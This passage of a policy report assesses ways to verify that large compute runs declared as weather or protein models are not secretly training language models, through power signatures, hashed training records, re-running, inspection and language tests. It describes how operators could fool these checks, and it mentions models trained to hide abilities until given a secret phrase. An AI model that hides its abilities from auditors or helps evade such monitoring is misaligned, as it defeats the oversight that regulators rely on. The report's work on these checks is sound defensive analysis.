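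Kimpson's permitted work was inference and idling. Using the check on a declared weather model is an untested extension, because the permitted work would itself be training and the check would have to distinguish it from the training of something else. A weather model of this size differs physically from a large language model, which is encouraging. But the 25 numbers are adapted from ones that Gargiulo and Kulp chose to separate training from inference, and they may miss differences between two kinds of training. Even on the easier task, the scores overlapped slightly, with permitted windows scoring up to 0.68 and training windows from 0.66 upwards.

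The recording must also include everything the operator will legitimately do. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A weather run contains several kinds of work, because training steps get longer when developers move to longer forecasts, and chips also pause to save or test the model. Inspectors would have to record each of these, including stages that begin weeks into the run. They would also need several sessions, because a check based on a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

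An incomplete recording is easy to notice because it causes constant alarms, but a corrupt one can let prohibited training go undetected without any such sign. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training run and raised no more alarms on permitted work than before. In the weather case, the operator could train the language model while inspectors recorded the supposed weather signature, then continue for 38 days undisturbed.

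Someone therefore has to confirm by other means that the recorded job is a weather model. The check could then show quite cheaply that the chips were still doing the same thing, and the laboratory would reveal only a pattern of electrical current. Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor on work known to be forbidden, which here would mean briefly training a language model on the same chips.

### Keeping a training record and re-running parts of it

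A verifier could in principle repeat the whole run and compare the results, but this would take as much compute as the original and still be inconclusive. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs from different random starting points end with different, equally valid parameters. Even from the same starting point, small hardware differences make long runs drift apart. Repeating only a few steps from a saved state, however, gives almost the same result each time.

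Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a monitoring scheme on this. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same one. The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly stops the work and hashes the model parameters in the chip's memory.
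2. The operator keeps a training record, consisting of the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the model and the optimiser's state). The verifier at first receives only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the operator has to show where in the record each one belongs.
4. The verifier picks a checkpoint, trains onwards from it with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

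Shavit's calculations assume one hash per chip every ten days on average, which would give about 3,900 over the weather run.

Because the comparison is never perfect, the verifier needs a measure of how close is close enough. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use

reproduction error = distance between the re-run and recorded checkpoints ÷ average distance of the two from the starting checkpoint.

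If the error is small, the model very probably trained on the recorded data during that stretch. A verifier who opens those batches and finds maps of temperature and pressure then knows what the model learned from during that stretch.

A modest number of checks can be enough. Suppose the operator recorded weather data for every step but used text in a tenth of them, worth about 10²³ FLOP. If the verifier re-runs s randomly chosen steps, the chance of hitting at least one false step is

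1 − 0.9ˢ,

which reaches 95% at 29 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier has to repeat about 50 steps on average to reach each chosen one, or some 1,460 in all. That is 33 minutes of work for the original 1,024 chips, or about 35 hours for 16 of them. Storage is the larger burden. The run has almost 2.5 million steps, so its checkpoints would take up about 210 TB.

The operator must hand over the hashes before learning which steps the verifier will choose. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built this order into a system for auditing companies that fine-tune language models for clients. They re-ran 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got exactly the same bits each time. They also tried concentrating the checks on steps where the loss or the size of the update looked odd. For several kinds of cheating, they calculated how many checks would give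 at least a 90% chance of checking a false step, then timed audits with that many checks on an honest run. Compared with purely random checks, these audits took 49% and 67% less time in two cases planned to catch a changed learning rate, but 38% more in one planned to catch skipped updates. A real auditor could not count on the savings, because calculating the number of checks required knowing which steps were false.

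#### False and incomplete records

A determined operator might look for a set of weather data that appears to have produced a language model's parameters. Choi and colleagues block this by computing the run's random seed from the hashes of all the training data. The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, so changing a single item changes both. The operator would have to find fake data that still fitted the checkpoints without being able to choose its order.

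They also found a test that takes little enough computation for a verifier to apply it to every part of the run. A model is briefly better at predicting data it has just trained on, so its loss on each batch should drop at the next checkpoint by more than its loss on unseen data. Testing 1% of the data this way and checking the seed takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run. The test exposes invented checkpoints and data that the operator claimed to use but skipped. It cannot expose undeclared text, because the verifier doesn't have that text to test. Re-running the training can reveal undeclared text, although a modest amount confined to a few stretches of the run might still escape detection.

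Choi and colleagues tested only language models of up to a billion parameters, and warn that the memorisation test may need adjusting for models that see a small dataset many times. Weather models such as AERIS are trained this way, and the drop in loss may be too small to notice after dozens of passes. This problem does not affect re-running, which does not depend on memorisation.

A record can also be accurate but incomplete. If an operator's chips alternated between training a weather model and a language model, and the operator submitted only the weather record, every step in it would pass. The hashes from the chips should reveal the omission, because some would match nothing in the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related trick, in which an operator presents pieces of different runs as a single run.

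Chip hashes are hard to apply at weather centres because many also run conventional simulations on the same hardware, and a simulation has no parameters to hash. Shavit saw no straightforward way for firmware to tell simulations from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from logging. A weather centre would have a good case for an exemption, but it could then train any model on the exempt chips without the training being logged.

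#### Cost and maturity

Re-running has become much more practical in 2026, at least for language models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the parameters at every update and replay 1% of the updates during the run. In their best results on several chips, with language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The checks caught nearly all insertions of undeclared data large enough to poison a model, and an operator would need far more data than that to train a language model in secret. The system lets outsiders ask whether a particular item was in the training data, and can reveal that undeclared data exists without disclosing the data itself. It depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter this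 program.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) went further and made every step of training a billion-parameter language model exactly repeatable, so that anyone can re-run any step on an ordinary computer. This made the core matrix operations several times slower. In April 2026, before these three systems appeared, Ansari rated proof of training as still needing research. That rating now looks slightly pessimistic for small models, but it still seems right for a run on a thousand chips.

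This method is intrusive for a laboratory with secrets. Xia et al. and Choi et al. both let the auditor see the model and the data. Shavit would instead have the operator load them into a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connections, and release only the verdict. Weather centres may mind less than most, since almost all of them train on the public ERA5 archive, but a drug company with its own protein measurements would mind a great deal.

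### Inspecting the data and the outer layers

An inspector who could see the code and the data would usually recognise a weather model within minutes. These features differ most:

- **Input.** A model like FourCastNet 3 takes in 72 decimal numbers, such as temperatures and wind speeds, at each of about a million points. A language model takes in whole numbers, each standing for a token.
- **Vocabulary.** The weather model has none. A language model comes with a list of tokens and a table of parameters with a row for each.
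- **Output.** The weather model returns decimal numbers for each point on the map. The language model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

An inspector should check the values as well as the format, because a dishonest operator could disguise text as weather data by letting each of the about 75 million values in a snapshot stand for a character. Real temperatures change smoothly from one point to the next and follow the seasons, which disguised text would not do. Since ERA5 is public, the inspector could also convert a fresh copy in the way the operator describes and compare its hashes with those of the operator's data.

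Proteins are harder to check this way. English split into single letters needs a vocabulary hardly larger than a protein model's, so the inspector would have to compare the sequences with known proteins. Under a rule like the biological threshold in Executive Order 14110, the inspector would also have to measure what share of the data was biological. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) singles out biological sequence data as a case that still needs a privacy-preserving check.

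A check on the subject of a training run might use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that hides code and data even from whoever runs the machine. The operator and the verifier would agree on a small program that reads a sample of the data and the shapes of the model's first and last layers. The chip would run the program and sign its answer, which might be as short as "72 decimal variables, no vocabulary, matches ERA5". If this worked as intended, the laboratory would reveal almost nothing beyond that answer.

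Inspecting a model inside a protected environment can't yet be relied on. Heim and colleagues judged that a cloud provider could not verify a customer's dataset or model design without seeing the customer's code or data, though they thought protected environments might eventually change that. Ansari's survey, citing an earlier source, found that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover jobs on several GPUs at once. That limit matters less for inspection than for training, because an inspection program could examine a checkpoint and a sample of data on one chip. Security is a more serious problem. Monfared and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly broken protected environments on ordinary processors, and that researchers have broken Nvidia's version at low cost. Nvidia does not claim to stop advanced physical attacks, and an operator who owns the chips has plenty of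 time to attempt them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind of inspection. The inspection would need little computation, and inspectors could do it before the first training step and repeat it at any checkpoint. They would still need hashes from the training run, because otherwise the operator could show them a genuine weather dataset and train on something else.

### Testing the model for language

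Testers can also examine what the model does. Shavit proposes running agreed tests on the final model inside the trusted cluster, including tests in which the verifier first fine-tunes the model on a task.

Testers can easily check how well the model forecasts the weather. They choose dates that were not in the training data, run the model and compare its forecasts with the weather that followed. Good forecasts would show that the operator had trained a weather model, but not how much of the 10²⁴ FLOP went into it. Subramanian and colleagues found that their weather models' error began to level off at much smaller compute budgets, so a model trained with a tenth of the computation might forecast almost as well. The operator could have spent the other nine tenths on a language model and hidden it from the testers.

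Language ability is harder to test for when the model cannot take text as input. A tester could add small input and output layers for text and train the model briefly, then do the same with a weather model of the same design and known training history. If the declared model learned much faster, it had probably been trained on text before. This test extends Shavit's fine-tuning idea and would first need trials on known models to measure how much learning speed varies among genuine weather models.

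A model that accepts text is easier to test, but its answers can be misleading. Choi and colleagues caution that developers can hide a model's abilities from auditors who only see its answers. For instance, a developer might train the model to output only forecasts until it receives a secret phrase. A poor score on a language test is therefore good evidence that a model lacks language ability if the laboratory is honest, but much weaker evidence if it may not be. Fine-tuning may reveal some hidden abilities, but it requires the laboratory to give testers access to the parameters, which are often its most valuable secret.

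The model can be tested during the run. After four days the chips would have done about 10²³ FLOP, and a language model trained that far can write fluent sentences. A test at that point could allow the run to be stopped with nine tenths of it left. Testing only at the end is riskier because the operator may already have copied the model.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What it can show in the weather case | What the laboratory reveals | When it works | Maturity in late 2026 |
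|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The chips are still doing the work that inspectors recorded | The pattern of current; inspectors must also witness the recording | During the run, with alarms in seconds | Tested on one chip, never on declared training |
| Training record and partial re-running | The recorded data produced the model | Data, code and checkpoints, to the verifier or inside a trusted cluster | Records from the first step; checks during or after the run | Demonstrated on language models of up to 14 billion parameters |
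| Inspection of data and outer layers | The data is weather data and the model has no vocabulary | Only the answer, if the protected environment is secure; otherwise code and data | Before the first step and at any checkpoint | No published test; protected environments need more development |
| Language tests | The model has no language ability that the tests can bring out | Use of the model, and its parameters for fine-tuning tests | From an early checkpoint onwards | Ordinary tests are routine; hidden abilities are hard to rule out |

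The training record is the most important of these because the other methods depend on it. Without its hashes, an inspector cannot know that the chips used the data presented for inspection, and a tester cannot know that the model came from the flagged run. Re-running proves only which files went into the model, so someone still has to look at them and confirm that they are weather maps. The signature check could reduce the number of return visits, if it turns out to work on training.

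### What a cloud provider knows about its customer

If the operator rents its chips, the cloud provider can offer some evidence without any new hardware. According to Heim and colleagues, providers typically hold the customer's name, address and payment details, records of which chips it ordered and for how long, and often data on power use and network traffic. The six commercial providers they interviewed said they often already collect such technical data to improve their services. Providers do not normally look at customers' code or data.

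Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider should verify the identity of any customer who wants enough chips to train a frontier model, ask what the chips are for, and compare the answer with automatic measurements of the job. The provider would follow up if the two disagreed or the measurements were unclear, and would report to the government only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The customer would give up very little confidentiality, and the provider could ask its questions before the run began. Ansari rates billing records as usable now and identity checks as achievable in the near term.

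In the weather case, this evidence is useful mainly for setting priorities, because it does not show what the chips are doing. If the customer is a national weather service, the declaration is plausible and a regulator might reasonably look elsewhere first. If the customer is a new company with no forecasters on its staff, the regulator has a reason to ask for a training record.

The amount of data a customer uploads, which providers often meter, doesn't reliably distinguish scientific models from language models either. Forty years of hourly ERA5 snapshots in FourCastNet 3's format take up about 105 TB. Training a language model with 14 billion parameters would require about 12 trillion tokens to use 10²⁴ FLOP, or 48 TB at 4 bytes per token. These sizes are close enough that compression or a different number format could make the language dataset the larger one.

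Knowing who the customer is also helps least with some of the companies best able to train large models. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all trained both weather models and language models. Google and Microsoft are also cloud providers, so they would be keeping the records of their own runs. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners. National laboratories such as Argonne and Oak Ridge train on their own supercomputers, so there is no separate provider to ask about their runs.

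## Whether science models can be kept apart from general-purpose ones

All these checks work only if a regulator with full information about a training run could tell whether it was producing a science model or a general-purpose one. That is easy for GraphCast or a chatbot. But developers now also build models that combine language with scientific data, and the rules do not all define the two categories in the same way.

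### From a weather model to a chatbot

FourCastNet 3 does not use language. ESM3 is slightly closer to a chatbot because it accepts a few keywords, but its outputs are still proteins.

A developer can go further by joining a biology model to a language model. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, using small general-purpose models such as Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters). They left the biology model unchanged, using Evo 2 for DNA and ESM3 for proteins, and added a small trainable layer that converted the biology model's numerical description of a sequence into a form the language model could read. They then trained the language model on worked examples so that it could answer questions in words, such as what an unfamiliar protein does.

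The Intern models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory combine the two much more thoroughly. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model, which the laboratory trained on 6 trillion tokens of text and images in addition to its predecessor's training. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes its successor, which has 397 billion parameters, and compares it with seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

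| Test | Intern-S2-Preview-397B | Range of the seven general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing DNA, RNA and protein sequences (Biology-Instructions) | 56.9 | 4.5–13.9 |
| Generating crystal structures (MP20, the laboratory's own test set) | 67.9 | 1.5–16.8 |
| Reasoning about molecular structure (MolecularIQ) | 61.5 | 38.9–76.4 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 86.9–91.0 |
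| Software engineering (SWE-Bench-Pro) | 61.6 | 43.6–69.2 |

This is a general-purpose model that is also very good at some scientific tasks. Its developers also trained it on ordinary conversation and drew on public collections of about 215,000 programming and command-line tasks.

Scientists also use general-purpose frontier models directly. OpenAI reports on its *Science* page that GPT-6 Astra helped produce a detailed proof from a proposed way of defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice.

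The answer to each test changes at a different point.

| Model | General-purpose in the EU? | Foundation model in US state law, size aside? | Under the lower biological threshold of Executive Order 14110? | Distinguishable from a language model by chip measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | No | No | No | Probably |
| ESM3, largest version | Unclear, probably no | Arguable | Yes | Barely |
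| Qwen3-4B joined to ESM3 | Depends on the base model's compute and the fine-tuning | Probably, through its base model | Probably no | No |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B | Very likely | Yes | Probably no | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Chip measurements become much less useful at the protein model, before any real language appears. The EU's classification changes when the model starts to reply in words, unless it can do so only for a narrow task. Fine-tuning can make a joined model this narrow. In the DNA experiments of Fesser and colleagues, the smaller model's accuracy on familiar kinds of problem rose from about 0.68 to 0.90 over 16 passes through the training examples. On disease pathways absent from its training, accuracy peaked at about 0.73 after two to four passes and fell back to 0.68 by the 32nd. They measured this only within biology, but a model trained this heavily on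 one task might well count as narrow, like the Commission's transcription model.

The executive order's lower threshold would have covered ESM3. It would probably not have covered Intern-S2-Preview, because of the text in that model's training data, even though the model scores four times as high on biological sequences as the best of the general-purpose models.

Whether a rule covers a model can also depend on how much compute was used to train it. By the parameter formula, training Intern-S1-Pro on 6 trillion tokens would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP if each token used just 2.8 billion of the model's trillion parameters. Even if each token used all of them, when the design uses only some, the total for that stage of training would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model therefore probably falls below California's 10²⁶ threshold, however general it is.

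### What scientists mean by a foundation model

Many science models are called "foundation models", the term that the US state laws use. Scientists mean something different by it, and they don't agree on a definition.

Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, trace the term "foundation model" to 2021, when it described models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. They call biology models "foundational mainly within that range", meaning the range of data and tasks their developers designed them for. For example, ESM2 can estimate the effect of a mutation in a protein it never saw in training, but not the effect of a change in DNA, because its vocabulary contains only amino acids.

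Trišović and colleagues define a foundation model more loosely, as one that is expensive to develop but efficient to adapt to many later tasks. Of the 1,629 models in their catalogue, 51% are language models and 16%, or about 260, are biology models.

Choi and colleagues are much stricter. They complain that researchers in computational science increasingly call their models foundation models without good reason, and propose that such a model should meet all of these conditions:

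- it learns from data covering a broad range of scientific applications or physical systems
- it works across different problems, tasks, geometries and physical conditions
- it can do so without retraining from scratch or changes to its structure
- people can reuse it as a base for other work

Choi and colleagues use the finite element method as their standard of comparison. Engineers apply this numerical technique to fluids, solids and electromagnetic fields with the same basic procedure. GraphCast would not meet that standard, because it learned about one physical system. They think that even Poseidon, a transformer built to solve many kinds of physical equation, has not yet been shown to be reusable enough.

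None of these definitions mentions language. A model that met the strict definition without producing language could plausibly satisfy California's conditions, but it would fail the EU's language criterion.

A laboratory's label is therefore poor evidence that a model is or isn't general-purpose. The label could still cause trouble, because a regulator deciding whether a developer designed a model for generality would look at how the developer described it.

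### Turning a science model into a general one

One objection to any exemption is that a developer could openly train a harmless science model and then convert it into a general-purpose one with little further training. Whether this would work depends on how much the science training helps with language.

The most direct evidence suggests that very little of what a model learns from protein sequences carries over to language. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in two stages. The first stage used protein sequences, piano music, artificial grammars, simple grid patterns or random numbers. The second used English, Dutch and Chinese text, with a new input layer so that the old tokens could not carry over. The models trained on proteins predicted text slightly better than models that skipped the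 first stage, but so did the models trained on random numbers. Protein training also didn't reduce how far the parameters moved during language training, and it had no significant effect on tests of language ability.

Music and artificial grammars did better, letting the models reach the same loss with about 60% of the usual number of tokens, but they didn't reliably improve scores on language tests either. Extra English text did much better than all the other data.

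Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, are more optimistic about training on data without language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly change state according to their neighbours. Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters first on 164 million tokens of these grid patterns, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The models needed as little as about 63% of the usual number of tokens to match ones trained only on the later data. Training first on the grid patterns also worked better than training first on ten times as much text. Veitsman and colleagues found the opposite with their own grid patterns and English Wikipedia.

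The two studies used different models, patterns and amounts of data, so they may disagree less than they seem to. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, every sequence followed its own rule, which the model had to work out from the earlier part of the sequence. They suspect that this skill is what carries over to text, mostly through the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) similarly suggests that abstract data may give a model mechanisms useful for several kinds of data.

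Weather records somewhat resemble cellular automata, since the state of each place depends on its surroundings a moment earlier. But the physics is the same in every example, so a weather model can store it once in its parameters and may never need to infer a new rule. Nobody appears to have tested whether weather training helps with language. GraphCast, with 36.7 million parameters, is too small to be turned into a capable chatbot. AERIS would be a more plausible starting point, because its largest versions are transformers with tens of billions of parameters.

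Even the optimistic result leaves most of the bill unpaid. Suppose someone wanted to turn the largest ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, into a chatbot. Cai and colleagues give 771 billion tokens for its training data and 15 trillion for Meta's language model Llama 3. Training ESM3 on that much text would take

6 × 98 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the protein training helped as much as the best grid patterns did, the computation needed for the conversion would fall to about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is still five times the computation used to train ESM3, so a regulator able to notice the original run should be able to notice the conversion. The developer could use less, but at 10²³ FLOP the model would be trained on about 170 billion tokens, around 1% of Llama 3's total. It would probably produce fluent text but contain little knowledge, and the run would already be at the limit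 for post-training in MIRI's draft treaty.

A conversion might look smaller than it is if the law counted each run separately, which California's does not.

Joining a science model to an existing language model, by contrast, takes little compute. Fesser and colleagues trained some of their protein models on 20,000 worked examples for eight passes. If an example averages 1,000 tokens, that is roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a 4-billion-parameter language model, less than a thousandth of the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft. But the general ability comes from the language model, which was already trained. A rule that covers large language models would have applied to that earlier training run, whether or not the protein model was exempt.

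Adding science to a general model can be just as cheap. The Shanghai laboratory trained a separate "memory" of 4 billion parameters on biology tasks and attached it to Intern-S2-Preview without altering the main model. For each token, both produce probabilities, and a small router decides how to combine them:

final probability = (1 − λ) × main model's probability + λ × memory's probability,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. This raised the average biology score from 56.9 to 60.3, while results in other areas stayed close to what they had been. A detector on the chips that trained the memory would have seen only a fairly small run. Its significance depends on a model trained elsewhere, so no classification of that run by itself, by size or by subject, would describe the finished system.

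### Methods and machines that help both

Someone who accepts that a weather model is harmless might still want to count its training run, on the grounds that the team learns how to train large models and could use that knowledge to train a chatbot.

The Intern models show that work under a scientific label can produce useful general methods. For Intern-S1-Pro, the laboratory changed how the model assigns tokens to its specialised parts so that each chip gets an equal share of the work. This and other improvements let it train a model four times the size of its predecessor with only about a 20% loss of efficiency. For Intern-S2-Preview, a small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time made reinforcement learning 1.7 times as fast. Any language-model developer could use these techniques. But the Intern models are language models, so an exemption limited to models without language wouldn't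 cover them.

The evidence from weather and protein models is weaker. ORBIT-2's developers had to handle inputs of billions of tokens, and something they learned might help a language model read very long documents. So far, though, most documented borrowing has been by science models from language models. AERIS uses components from Llama 3, and Cai and colleagues note that biology models took their architecture and much of their terminology from language models. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Models Team Fact Sheet* describes the department's scientific programme as building on industry's advances in AI.

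Counting a run also does little to contain what people learn from it. If a weather centre reports its run and then publishes its method, a language-model developer can still read the paper. This argument matters mainly to a regime that restricts research itself, as MIRI's draft does. It is a weak reason for the EU or California to include weather models, because their rules concern the harm a particular model could do.

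The computers used to train science models are much easier to repurpose than the models themselves. The AERIS speed record used 60,480 GPUs, six in each of 10,080 nodes of the Aurora supercomputer. An operator could finish training a forecast model on those chips and start training a language model on them the next day. An exemption for the science run is therefore reasonable only if the chips remain monitored. If the exemption covered the whole facility, the operator would have one of the largest unmonitored clusters in the world.

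### How long an exemption by subject would last

A growing number of models fall between science models and general-purpose ones, and governments are paying for some of them. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced a family of openly downloadable science models, which it expects others to adapt into laboratory assistants, stand-ins for simulations and scientific copilots. According to *About Genesis-Science-1*, the first of these will train on whole research workflows, including old Fortran code, command-line tools, simulation logs and failed runs. The programme is also seeking contributions of scientific text, code and documentation. A model that learns to plan a project, write software and recover from its own errors has general abilities, even if it is called a science model.

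Developers may also have a technical reason to merge the two kinds of model. *Intern-S1-Pro* reports that a large model trained jointly on general and scientific tasks beat specialised models at several scientific tasks, even when the training data for those tasks was similar. Mixing the general and scientific data directly risked making the model worse at both kinds of task, so the laboratory rewrote database entries as sentences and varied the wording of its instructions. The result comes from a developer with an interest in large general models, but if it holds up elsewhere, more scientific training will take place inside language models.

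The effect of an exemption then depends on its wording. Under the EU's language criterion, most of the mixed models would fall outside the exemption. It would remain accurate but cover a shrinking share of scientific work, and some laboratories would have duties meant for chatbot companies. An exemption for models "intended for scientific research" would be too broad. Genesis-Science-1 would qualify, but so might a frontier language model from a company willing to describe it that way.

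None of this makes FourCastNet 3 harder to classify. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that a predictive science model generally works on a problem that people have defined, with fixed inputs and outputs. Such models also remain in demand. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the US think tank IFP, concludes that off-the-shelf language models alone will not meet the programme's goals and that many of its challenges need purpose-built models.

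The size of weather data is one reason to expect weather models to stay separate from general-purpose ones for some time. One FourCastNet 3 snapshot contains about 75 million values, nearly 300 times the 256,000 tokens that Intern-S2-Preview's training allowed in a single sequence. *Intern-S2-Preview* also reports that general-purpose language models often failed to produce long numerical forecasts because they reached their length limit or got the format wrong. To avoid this, its developers added a separate forecasting module that outputs numbers directly. Someone could attach a full weather model to a chatbot in the same way, but the weather model would still be a recognisable component with its own training run.

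Input size does not keep protein models apart from general-purpose ones. Cai and colleagues note that ESM2 represents a protein of 300 amino acids as only 300 tokens, which would fit easily into a chatbot's input. The boundary between scientific and general-purpose models will therefore probably blur first in biology and last in weather forecasting.
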